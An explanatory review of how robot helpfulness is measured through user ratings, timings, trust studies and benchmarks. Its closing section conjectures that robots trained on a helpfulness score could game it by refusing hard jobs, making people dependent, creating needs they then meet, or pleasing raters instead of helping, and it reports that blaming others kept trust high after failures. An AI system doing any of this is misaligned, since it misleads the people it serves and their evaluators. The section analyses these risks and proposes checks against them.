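Most studies of perceived helpfulness use a rating scale. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), 18 people used a joystick to steer a robot arm designed to recognize their goal. After trying each version, they answered "How helpful was the robot's behavior?" on a seven-point scale. The researchers also recorded task time and the amount of joystick input. Everyone used the arm throughout, so these data can rank the versions but can't show how much time or effort any of them saved compared with doing the task by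 hand.

A single question about help leaves people to decide what counts as help. Longer questionnaires separate speed from ease. *Help or Hindrance* (2025) tested a robotic crash cart, a trolley that holds emergency medical supplies. People rated, among other things, whether the cart helped them work quickly, improved their performance, and made the task easier. They preferred a cart that told them aloud where to find things and gave reminders visually to one that showed them where to find things and gave reminders aloud, and they rated both above an ordinary cart. These answers are more specific, but they are still beliefs, because someone who says the cart made them faster is estimating how long they would have taken without it.

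Ratings also change with experience. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) compared two AI assistants, neither of them a robot, that gave people alerts during a time-critical task. People found one assistant helpful in 92.9% of scenes and the other in 83.8%. The gap widened over the 20 scenes because ratings of the second assistant fell, so a survey after the first few scenes would have missed much of the difference. People found the task about equally taxing with both assistants, so ratings of help can differ even when the effort feels similar.

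Interviews can show why people give the ratings they do. In *Control Without Control* (2026), one person liked a robot that adapted to its user because "it was much faster", and another liked it because "it moved slower, like I wanted". Both might have rated it six out of seven, which would have hidden the disagreement. But interviews can only cover what people noticed, and a cook who finds the butter already on the counter may not realize that the robot put it there.

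Researchers can also ask people which robot they would choose as a partner. This makes people distinguish between robots they rate equally, but they may choose one for reasons other than its help, such as its looks or how safe they feel near it. Unless working alone is an option, people may also choose a robot when they would rather work alone.

### The closest thing to a direct comparison

Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, used all of these options except long interviews, and also had people work alone. Eighteen people built towers of toy bricks from memory. Each tower had seven layers of four bricks, and the fourth brick for each layer was on the far side of the table, so people had to get up to fetch it.

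Everyone built one tower alone, one with a small wheeled robot that helped only when asked, and one with a proactive robot. Both robots could fetch a brick or name the next colour. The proactive one announced mistakes and fetched the fourth brick without being asked. The ratings below are averages on a seven-point scale, where seven means strong agreement.

| | Alone | Robot helps when asked | Proactive robot |
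|---|---|---|---|
| The task was physically demanding | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| The task was mentally demanding | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| The robot was helpful | – | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| The robot was too slow | – | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| People who preferred this way of working | 1 | 5 | 12 |

People finished soonest when they worked alone, and the two robots' times didn't differ significantly. When calculated from makespan, *H* was therefore negative for both robots, although people gave both high ratings for helpfulness.

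The ratings fit the measurements much better if the cost function counts trips across the table. Someone working alone made seven trips. The proactive robot was meant to make all seven, and with the other robot, 88% of people asked for at least five deliveries. For them, relative helpfulness was at least 5/7, or about 0.71. Arreghini and colleagues conclude that people will give up some efficiency for less effort and a better interaction. The ratings could also have other causes, such as the robot's novelty, but they don't contradict *H* if the cost function includes the work the robot took over.

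The study can't show how closely ratings follow *H*, because the two robots saved people similar amounts and received similar ratings. A better test would include robots that save a lot, a little and nothing.

People misjudged how many errors they made. The researchers counted 6 errors when people worked alone and 10 when they worked with the robot that waited for requests, but people estimated 12 and 6, so they believed they had made half as many errors with the robot. The robot may not have caused the increase, since each condition used its own colour pattern and one pattern may have been harder to remember. But a harder pattern wouldn't explain why people thought they had done better.

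People's answers also depended on how researchers asked. The two robots' helpfulness ratings were almost the same and close to the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference. But when asked to choose, 78% of people said the proactive robot was the most useful. Only 67% preferred working with it, so at least two people preferred a way of working that they didn't consider the most useful.

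An operator at a nearby desk secretly controlled the robot, so it rarely misunderstood what people were doing. A robot that had to work this out for itself would sometimes bring the wrong brick and might be less popular.

### Who should start the help

Arreghini and colleagues were following up *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution* (Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues, 2016), in which 18 people arranged objects on a tray with a two-armed robot called PR2. One version of the robot helped when the person said "Robot, can you help me?", another helped when a step took longer than expected, and a third helped whenever it could.

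Thirteen of the 18 people gave their top ranking to the robot that helped whenever it could, four to the one that waited to be asked, and one to the robot that stepped in after a delay. Fourteen ranked the delayed robot last, and some called it lazy or hesitant. In a separate question, 12 people preferred to let the robot take the initiative, and six wanted to control it themselves.

Later papers describe this research differently. Arreghini and colleagues write that most people in the 2017 journal version wanted to control when the robot helped, while Freedman and colleagues say that people wanted both some control and a more proactive robot. The 2016 results may reconcile these accounts. People preferred control to a robot that helped only when they seemed stuck, but most were willing to give up control to a robot that helped all the time. In *Impact of Robot Initiative on Human-Robot Collaboration*,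 people likewise preferred a robot that decided when to help, even though they were more afraid of it than of one that needed an instruction for every action.

In the study by Baraglia and colleagues, nobody could have completed the tray alone, because one object was always in an area that only the robot could enter. By the usual convention in planning, *H* is therefore infinite for all three robots, and only the differences between the robots are informative. The robot that waited to be asked was slower than the one that helped whenever it could, but people rated their interactions with the two about equally. They gave a lower rating to the interaction with the robot that stepped in after a delay. That robot did only one or two actions per tray, while the other two did about half the work.

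Baraglia and colleagues conclude that the ratings seemed to follow how much the robot did rather than how quickly the team finished. This is partly due to the questionnaire, because one of the five statements used for the rating was that the person and the robot had contributed equally. A robot that does half the work naturally scores higher on that statement.

### Different people, different robots

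A preference for proactive help may also depend on who receives the help. In *When May I Help You?* (Vitry, Maeder and colleagues, 2026), 28 pairs of people tried to solve an escape room with NICO, a child-sized humanoid robot that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half the pairs, the robot answered only when someone said its name and otherwise passed on scheduled hints. For the others, it responded to everything anyone said and, after 90 seconds of silence, asked how they were getting on.

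The proactive robot and the one that waited received similar ratings overall, but ratings varied with people's experience with robots. People with little experience rated the proactive robot as more competent (7.67 against 5.19) and felt less discomfort with it. People with more experience rated the robot that waited as more intelligent (3.70 against 2.95, on a different scale). Vitry and colleagues suggest that people who feel unsure of themselves want a robot that leads, while confident people want one that waits until they need it.

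The experienced group considered the proactive robot less intelligent than the other, even though they were faster with it on the third puzzle. In that puzzle, they had to identify robots around the room by name, which took them an average of 247 seconds with the proactive robot and 599 seconds with the other. They may have thought they could manage without asking for help, in which case the proactive robot was useful because it joined in without being asked.

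These group differences need confirmation. Vitry and colleagues split people into two groups in four ways, by their experience with robots, language models and escape rooms and by how outgoing they were, and compared about a dozen measures within each group. That is nearly 100 comparisons, of which about five would look significant by chance. They report 18 significant results, so chance alone probably doesn't explain all of them, but any single one could be a fluke. The two people in a pair also shared a session, so their ratings and times are not independent.

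The same problem affects the success rates. Thirteen of the 14 pairs with the robot that waited solved the room, compared with 10 of the 14 with the proactive one. The paper reports a *p*-value of 0.077 for this difference, which matches a calculation that counts the two members of each pair separately. Counting each pair once gives about 0.33, so the study offers little evidence that the proactive robot made people less successful.

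Neither questionnaire directly measures whether the robot helped, and someone could find a robot highly intelligent but still wish it had kept quiet.

### Help that people don't want or won't ask for

Unrequested help can make people feel less capable. Harari and Amir (2025) tested this in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* with two experiments in which people read a short scenario and imagined themselves in it. The AI helper was a chat assistant, not a robot. In the first experiment, 761 working adults imagined preparing a client presentation. In some versions they asked ChatGPT or a colleague for help, and in others ChatGPT or the colleague offered it unprompted.

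People agreed more with statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence" when they got help they hadn't asked for. This feeling of threat rose from 2.37 to 2.70 with ChatGPT and from 1.83 to 2.83 with the colleague. The effect was small for ChatGPT, where whether people had asked for help accounted for less than 1% of the variation in threat. People who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help and expected it to improve their productivity less.

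The second experiment, with 571 people, used an imaginary assistant built into PowerPoint. It either waited for a request, offered to help and asked whether to proceed, or delivered a finished draft. Average threat was 2.47 when it waited, 2.93 when it asked and 2.84 when it delivered the draft. Asking permission didn't make unrequested help less threatening than just providing it. A robot that asks "Shall I get the butter?" could still avoid fetching butter that nobody needs, but the cook may still feel that the robot thinks they are slow.

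People are often slow to ask for help, so robots should not always wait for a request. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots*, San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues (2025) had 20 people build a 32-piece model with a robot arm that passed them parts. The researchers hid one piece in a cardboard box so that people would get stuck. Anyone who said "NEED HELP" could talk to a human assistant outside the room.

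People took an average of 2.1 minutes to ask for help after realizing they needed it, in a task that lasted about 26 minutes. Two never asked. Two didn't finish the model, and two more finished it without the missing piece. In interviews, 13 people said they worried about bothering the assistant, and seven said they feared being judged.

Most participants thought they would find it easier to ask a robot, and one expected to ask "much sooner and more often". No robot gave such help in the study, so these are predictions. In Harari and Amir's imagined office, by contrast, people felt more threatened after asking ChatGPT for help than after asking a colleague. Neither result shows how people would feel about asking a real robot in their own kitchen.

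Requests are therefore an unreliable sign of need. A robot that waits to be asked may get good ratings for respecting the person's control and still leave that person stuck for two minutes. But 9 of the 20 people worried that a robot would offer help too promptly, and 7 wanted hints rather than complete help. Of those 7, 5 wanted the robot to point to the piece they needed and 2 wanted more general hints.

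### Why ratings and measurements can disagree

If a person dislikes losing control, a robot can reduce their work without making them happier. In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012) gave ten people with spinal cord injuries a robot arm to use over three weeks. Some controlled every movement of its gripper, while others clicked on an object on a screen and the arm picked it up by itself. Both groups took about the same time. The second group needed much less effort to operate the arm but was not correspondingly more satisfied.

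The satisfaction questionnaire measured how the arm affected people's sense of competence, adaptability and self-esteem, rather than effort, according to an earlier report on the study, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, 2010). The people who steered the arm themselves became faster with practice, and may have felt more capable as a result. Most of the ten couldn't pick up any of the test objects without the arm, so gaining that ability may also have mattered far more to them than a few extra clicks.

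In the two studies behind *Control Without Control*, most people who discussed control felt they had it when the robot responded to what they were doing, even if they hadn't given it a command. A few still wanted an explicit signal. Freedman and colleagues cite experiments in which Gombolay and colleagues found that people were content to let a robot assign the work if this made the team more efficient.

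Interruptions can make a robot less helpful as well as make it seem so. In the escape room, people who were used to language models took 906 seconds on the second puzzle with the proactive robot and 581 with the one that waited. The robot had no special information about this puzzle, so its comments may mostly have disturbed the pair's conversation. A lower rating for such a robot would match the measured times. Ratings and measurements would conflict if an interruption annoyed the person but saved time overall.

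People also judge a robot by whether it does what they expect. In *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018), 14 people worked with a robot that followed either the lowest-cost plan or one designed to be easier to predict. They rated the predictable robot higher on every measure. If the predictable plan takes more steps, a planner that counts only steps will score that robot as less helpful. But someone who can tell where a robot is going next doesn't have to keep checking on it, so a cost function that also counted the person's attention might favour the predictable robot.

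Finally, people can credit a robot only for work they know about. A robot that spends five minutes noisily rearranging the counter may seem more helpful than one that preheated the oven before the cook came in. This may partly explain why people rated the busier robots higher in the tray experiment. It also fits the studies by Kulkarni and colleagues, whose viewers mostly failed to recognize a robot's assistance unless it showed them what it had done. Ratings probably understate the help of a robot that works while nobody is watching.

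### Whether the person has the last word

One position is that the person's judgement defines help, so a robot has helped if the person it worked for says so. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) applied a form of this in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, letting 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjust how much a robot arm assisted them until they were satisfied. All 17 settled on a level. The researchers never had to specify a cost function, because each person judged the assistance by their own criteria.

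Relying on each person's own judgment of the robot's help has advantages when people want different things. If one person wants a robot arm to move faster and another wants it slower, no single speed is most helpful to both, and neither person is mistaken.

A cook who is late for work and cares only about leaving sooner is a hard case for this position. The cook says that the robot saved five minutes, but a clock shows that breakfast took five minutes longer than it does without the robot. If the cook's opinion defines help, then whether the robot helped depends on whether the cook has looked at the clock, even though breakfast took the same time either way. People do make such mistakes. The tower builders were wrong about their errors, and software developers have believed that AI tools sped them up when the tools slowed them down.

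The other position is that the person's judgement is evidence about help, often good evidence, but can be wrong. In *How voice and helpfulness shape perceptions in human–agent teams*, Westby, Radke and colleagues tested voice assistants that made either helpful or unhelpful contributions while a team solved a puzzle. Ratings of the assistant's intelligence depended on the quality of its contributions, and a human-sounding voice made no significant difference. By the end, teams with helpful and unhelpful assistants performed about equally well, perhaps because people had learned to ignore the bad advice. The ratings therefore showed a difference between the assistants that was not visible in the teams' final performance.

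This position is hard to defend when a robot arm user knows all the facts. They know that the automatic mode takes no longer and needs fewer clicks, but say that manual control helps them more because they want to do the reaching themselves. No recording could show that they are mistaken. A researcher who replies that the automatic mode really helped more is only insisting that help should be measured in clicks.

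The cook is wrong about the number of minutes, while the person with the arm is deciding how much a click matters compared with doing something for themselves. A reasonable approach is to let people decide how much each kind of burden matters to them, and to measure how much of each there was.

For example, suppose that the proactive robot in the tower task spares someone seven trips across the table but makes the job a minute longer. If they would accept *w* seconds of extra time to avoid one trip, then

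*H* = 7*w* − 60

and the robot helps if *w* is more than about 8.6 seconds. Someone with a bad knee might accept 30 seconds per trip, and someone in a hurry only two. They would disagree about whether the robot helped, and both would be right. Either could still be wrong about having made fewer errors.

People may not know what *w* is for them until they have lived with the robot for a while, and it may change when their knee gets better. It can also be hard to tell which part of a judgement is about amounts. The people who imagined unrequested help from an AI assistant felt less competent and expected the assistant to do less for their productivity. Feeling less competent is bad for them even if the help was excellent, so it should count against the help. Their expectation about productivity is a prediction, and timing them with and without the assistant could prove it wrong.

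## Trust and the evaluation of robot partners

A person's expectation that a robot will save them time is close to what researchers mean by trust. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

Reliance is a behavior, and it doesn't always match how much the person trusts the robot. A cook with little trust in the robot may still rely on it to take a pie out of the oven because both their hands are in a bowl of dough. Another cook may trust the robot completely and still take the pie out themselves because they enjoy it.

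Trust is calibrated when it matches what the robot can do. If the robot drops one pie in twenty and the cook expects it to drop half of them, the cook will probably do the job alone or stand over the robot while it works. If the robot drops half and the cook expects it to drop only one in twenty, the cook will lose a lot of pies. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) similarly calls reliance appropriate when people follow an AI system's correct advice and reject its incorrect advice.

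Trust can change *H* even if the robot stays the same. Suppose a job takes a person ten minutes alone, and a robot needs two minutes of instruction and succeeds 90% of the time. If the person has to redo the job after a failure, the robot saves them seven minutes on average. Someone who trusts the robot less and also watches it for five minutes saves only two. Watching can be worthwhile if it catches mistakes while they are easy to fix, but with a reliable robot it mostly uses up the time the robot was meant to save.

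### Whether help and trust reinforce each other

Freedman and colleagues describe trust and helpfulness as coupled. A robot that helps someone can increase their trust, and someone who trusts a robot is more likely to accept its help instead of avoiding it. They state this as a premise and don't test it.

There is good evidence that trust depends on how well a robot performs. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) summarizes Hancock and colleagues' 2021 meta-analysis of 142 studies, in which trust correlated at 0.60 with the robot's performance, 0.45 with its other attributes and 0.27 with the person's ability. *A meta-analysis of vulnerability and trust in human–robot interaction* similarly recommends improving performance, especially where people are unsure how reliable the robot will be.

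But performance isn't the same as help. The robot with the pretzels carries its bag flawlessly and saves the person almost nothing.

Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, measured people's trust in a robot before and after it failed. Fifty-four people took turns with the robot placing pieces in six puzzles. After a first puzzle without mistakes, trust averaged 6.66 out of 7. In the second puzzle, the robot froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip one, and average trust fell to 5.69. Two more failures in later puzzles didn't lower trust significantly further.

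When the robot misplaced or failed to grip a piece, people trusted it more if it admitted that something had gone wrong. In one version it apologized vaguely and left any repair to the person. In another it explained the mistake and fixed it. Trust didn't differ significantly between the two, although only the first left the person with extra work. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest difference, but it gives no sign that trust was closely related to the person's effort.

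Every group in this study saw failures, so some of the drop after the first puzzle could have happened without them. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust fell after a block of trials without errors and rose after the robot failed. This result is unusual, but it shows why a study of failures also needs a group that sees none.

Westby and colleagues tested help most directly, using voice assistants. People found the helpful assistants more trustworthy, even though teams with those assistants did no better in the end. People therefore seem to have judged the assistants more by the quality of their advice than by its effect on the result.

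### Trust without help

People can also come to trust a robot that helps them very little. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 80 students searched an outdoor area for cubes that they needed to decode a message. They took turns with a robotic dog controlled by a hidden operator. The dog either found useful cubes or mostly failed to. It also either followed the student around and celebrated their finds, or kept its distance.

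Students trusted the attentive dog that performed badly about as much as the dogs that performed well. When the dogs then recommended answers to visual reasoning puzzles, students also followed its wrong recommendations about as often as those of the dogs that had performed well. They trusted the dog much less when it was inattentive and performed badly.

This may not carry over to tasks with higher stakes, where a mistake is harder to forgive than a missed cube in a game. *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services*, a review, describes a study in which older adults liked a robot's social behaviour but lost trust in it when it made a mistake with medication.

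Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, also found greater trust without clearly better results. People solved two puzzles with a small talking robot that either offered encouragement and guidance or mostly waited for questions. On one of the two trust scales, which ran from 0 to 100, the encouraging robot scored 67 and the other 39. Task accuracy was 66% with the encouraging robot and 60% with the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Sessions with the encouraging robot also took about two minutes longer.

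These figures come from 24 people. Heron and Lau had left out five sessions in which the robot could hardly understand what people said. Including them cut the estimated effect on trust by about half, and the data no longer ruled out zero effect. Better guidance may also have helped people in ways that accuracy didn't measure, such as making the puzzles less frustrating.

### Whether trust makes people accept help

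*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 people who each made 60 deliveries of medicine in an online simulation of a hospital. For every delivery, they could send a robot by itself or steer it by hand. A statistical model then estimated whether each person's trust was high or low at each delivery.

People sent the robot on all of the simple deliveries and 91% of the complex ones when their trust was high, and on 51% and 46% when it was low. Some of this difference arises because the model infers trust partly from these same choices. But people also rated their trust after each delivery, and the ratings generally rose with the model's estimates.

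The results also suggest how refusing help can keep trust low. In the model, a successful delivery changed low trust to high 21% of the time, while steering by hand never did. People with low trust sent the robot on about half of the simple deliveries, and it succeeded on three-quarters of those. Each delivery therefore had about an 8% chance of raising their trust to high, so the change would take about 12 deliveries on average, compared with about six if they had sent the robot every time.

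Accepting the help wasn't necessarily a good idea, though. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering by hand earned 30. With a success rate of 75%, sending the robot earned an average of 12.5 points. The robot needed to succeed about 87% of the time to match steering by hand. The people who trusted it most were therefore making the worse choice, unless avoiding the steering was worth at least 17.5 points to them.

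Differences in trust between people poorly predict who will rely on a machine. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed research on automation and found that the correlation between trust and dependence across people was quite low on average. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI, partly because of social barriers to asking an expert. Mangalindan and colleagues instead tracked how trust changed from one delivery to the next. People may rely on a robot more as their own trust grows, even if the most trusting person isn't the one who uses it most.

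The link from performance to trust is well established, and the link from trust to acceptance has some support. Nobody seems to have tested whether people trust a robot more when it saves them more effort, with its accuracy held constant. The claim that help and trust keep reinforcing each other also depends on accepted help being useful, and the delivery robot example shows that it isn't always.

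### Choosing a robot by its score

A published helpfulness score would let people compare robots before they had built up trust in any of them. It could also help someone with a large job decide whether a robot is worth waiting for.

The number of minutes saved is more useful for this than relative helpfulness. In the earlier example, the robot removed 40% of the work of moving a sofa and 20% of the work of loading a truck, but it saved four minutes on the sofa and an hour on the truck. If the robot is busy for the next half hour, someone who just wants to finish as early as possible should move the sofa alone and wait for help with the truck, assuming they can't start loading before the robot arrives.

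An average can hide how a robot behaves on a bad day. Here are three invented robots that help with dinner:

| Robot | Nine dinners in ten | One dinner in ten | Average saved | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Saves 3 min | Saves 3 min | 3 min | 0 |
| Risky | Saves 10 min | Costs 50 min | 4 min | 18 min |
| Lifesaver | Costs 2 min | Saves 58 min | 4 min | 18 min |

The risky robot has a higher average than the steady one, but it ruins about 36 evenings a year, so someone who often has guests would probably prefer the steady robot. Freedman and colleagues suggest also reporting the standard deviation. That would show buyers that the risky robot is unpredictable, but wouldn't distinguish it from the lifesaver, which is a minor nuisance on most days and occasionally prevents a disaster. Buyers would need to know how often each robot leaves people worse off, and by how much.

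Minutes are also a poor unit for some kinds of harm. If a robot's mistake causes a burn instead of a late dinner, the time it saves may never make up for it, so evaluators should list injuries and breakages separately.

Short tests can miss the risky robot's failures altogether. A test of ten dinners has a 35% chance of including none of them, and the robot would then seem to save ten minutes every time. Real owners would eventually see the failures, and their trust might fall further than the robot's average performance suggests it should. According to *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Hancock and colleagues found that bad experiences lower trust more than equally good ones raise it.

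### Explaining a failed attempt

A robot that tracks how helpful it is could also give a better explanation than "I was trying to help." It might say, "I got out the pie plate because you usually bake on Sundays. That normally saves you a minute, but today it slowed you down by two." The cook can check this against what happened and tell the robot to stop guessing on Sundays.

This may not restore much trust. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes an analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert that combined 22 studies of trust repair, covering 3,763 participants. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was so small that Esterwood doesn't consider it practically meaningful.

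The reason for the failure may matter too. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), a human or robotic partner ran into a hazard and then explained why. When the partner said it had failed to detect the hazard, people's view of its trustworthiness recovered in all respects. When it said it had knowingly taken a risky route for the sake of the mission, their view of its ability recovered, but not their view of its goodwill or integrity.

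A robot that maximizes average helpfulness could lose its partner's trust, because it would sometimes take a risk on purpose. If it fetched a plate that a cook turned out not to need, its honest explanation would be, "I knew you might not need the plate, but it was worth the chance." The cook would presumably mind this less than being led into danger, but people may forgive a robot that misread them more easily than one that knowingly risked wasting their time.

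In the delivery experiment, denying responsibility was the best way to keep trust high. After a failure, trust stayed high 88% of the time if the robot blamed something else, and 67% of the time if it apologized and promised to do better. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot is at fault. A record of what the robot did and how much it hindered the person would make a false denial easier to detect.

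*A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found that compensation was the most effective way to repair trust and make people willing to work with the robot again. *H* could help determine how much compensation to offer. For example, a robot that has delayed someone by five minutes could do a job that would have taken them at least that long.

### What robot benchmarks report now

Most tests of robots don't measure any of this. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) combines data from four widely used benchmarks in which simulated robot arms handle objects, covering 44 control programs and 395,092 trials. A full success scores 1, and some benchmarks give partial credit for an unfinished task. No person takes part in the tasks, so the scores can't show whether a robot improves on what a person would achieve alone or reduces that person's effort.

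These benchmarks don't stay difficult for long. Yang, Goh and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best program has an expected score of at least 50% on nine-tenths of its tasks. Benchmarks that were hard when they came out became saturated 7 to 21 months later. Only the newest, RoboDojo, isn't saturated yet. The best score on it rose from 21% to 42% within four months of its release in July 2026, and Anthropic has since reported 65% for its general-purpose model Claude Fable 5.2. Yang, Goh and colleagues expect RoboDojo to be saturated around September 2027.

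Even when a benchmark is saturated and no longer separates the best robots, those robots may still be of little use to anyone. If a robot fails half the time and the person then has to redo the job, it helps only if dealing with it takes less than half as long as doing the job alone. That limit is hard to meet for RoboDojo tasks such as pouring balls into a vase, which a person could do in a few seconds. Instructing even a robot that never failed would probably take longer than that. Such a robot might still help someone who had a hundred vases to fill and needed to explain the job only once.

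A success rate can also improve because the robot takes longer. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested one of OpenAI's general-purpose models on 12 benchmarks, after letting it study recorded demonstrations. When the researchers allowed up to ten times the usual number of steps, its success rate on RoboDojo roughly tripled, to 81.9%. This was a real achievement, because the model noticed and corrected its mistakes. But a person waiting for a robot to finish a task would care whether it took two minutes or twenty. On real robots, the researchers found that safety, mechanical limits and the need to act in time made it hard to improve success by allowing extra steps.

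One paper proposes benchmarks that start from people's needs and judge how useful the outcome is, with time continuing to pass while the robot thinks. In the paper's prototype, the model sometimes focused on its current step and failed to account for other changes it had made, such as leaving a refrigerator open. A test that checks only whether the milk is on the table would miss the open door, which somebody then has to close.

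This comes closer to measuring help, but it would still need a solo baseline for comparison.

### The cost of measuring people's effort

Researchers could add a baseline fairly cheaply, because they would need to collect it only once for each task. RoboDojo has 54 test cases. If 20 people did each one alone, and each run took two minutes including setup, the baseline would take 36 hours. Heron and Lau gave people a $15 gift card for about half an hour, and at that rate paying participants would cost about $1,100. Researchers would also have to build physical copies of the simulated tasks or use virtual reality, which may slow people down.

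Measuring people's effort with a robot costs more because every new robot needs new trials. Yang, Goh and colleagues cover 27 control programs tested on RoboDojo. Testing each with 20 people per task would take 972 hours and about $29,000 in payments to participants, not counting staff, robots and repairs. Several of the programs might be out of date by the time the trials ended.

Even this would give only 20 runs of each task per robot. A harmful mistake that happens once in a hundred runs would have an 18% chance of appearing in them. Experiments with people also go wrong in ways that simulations don't. Besides the five sessions with failed conversations, some of Heron and Lau's participants didn't turn up, and replacing them meant that the assignment to robots was no longer fully random.

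A cheaper approach would be to keep the large simulated tests and add trials with people for a small sample of tasks and robots. The simulations would provide success rates and completion times, and the trials would measure how long people spend instructing, checking and repairing. Together they would give a rough estimate of *H* for the other tasks, as long as the people's part of the work didn't vary too much between robots.

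### If robots learn to maximize the score

Once a score matters to buyers, companies have a reason to train robots to raise it. There seem to be no published cases of a household robot that learned to inflate its helpfulness score, so the risks below are mostly conjecture based on how the measures work, though some have documented parallels.

A robot might choose only the jobs that make it look good. If it helps with both the sofa and the truck, its average relative helpfulness is 0.3, and the person saves 64 minutes. If it refuses to load the truck, its average rises to 0.4, but the person saves only 4 minutes. Counting a refused job as zero would fix this, because the robot that moves only the sofa would then average 0.2. But someone would still have to decide which jobs count as refused, since no robot can help with everything.

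A robot could also score better by making people dependent on it, because *H* rises when someone gets worse at working alone. Even if the robot doesn't plan this, training that rewards a rising score could favour habits such as always taking over the hard part of a recipe, so that the cook never learns it. The nearest documented parallel is the software developers who were reluctant to work without AI, but nobody had trained the tools to cause that reluctance.

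Measuring against the person's ability before the robot arrived would remove this incentive, but it would give the wrong result for someone whose abilities change for other reasons. If a cook develops arthritis, the robot saves them more work than before, and the old baseline would not reflect that.

A robot can also create a need and then meet it, like the one that moved the flour to a high cupboard. Suppose a pie takes a cook 60 minutes alone and 50 with the robot, so *H* is 10. With the flour out of reach, the pie takes 65 minutes alone. It still takes 50 with the robot, which can fetch the flour while the cook does something else, so *H* rises to 15 because of a problem the robot made. Using a baseline that starts from the kitchen as it would have been without the robot would correct this, but after a few months nobody may know where the flour would have been.

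The effects on other people are better documented, at least in simulation. Some simulated assistants that learned to serve one user left a bystander with less influence than an assistant acting at random would have. For example, a household robot scored only on its owner's time could learn to leave its mess in a housemate's room.

If the score came from human ratings, a robot could try to please people instead of saving them work. Researchers designed the robotic dog's behaviour by hand, so it isn't an example of a robot gaming a score. But it shows that a robot that performs badly can still win trust by following people around and celebrating their successes. A robot trained on ratings might well discover something similar, since a happy dance is easier to learn than finding the right cube.

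Evaluators can check for dependence and invented needs by having the robot do nothing on randomly chosen days. Comparing those days with the others shows how much time the robot saves the person now. Comparing them with timings from before the robot arrived shows whether the person has become slower without it. The robot that moves the flour would do well in the first comparison, because the cook would struggle without it, but the second would show that the cook's work took longer on those days than it did before the robot arrived.
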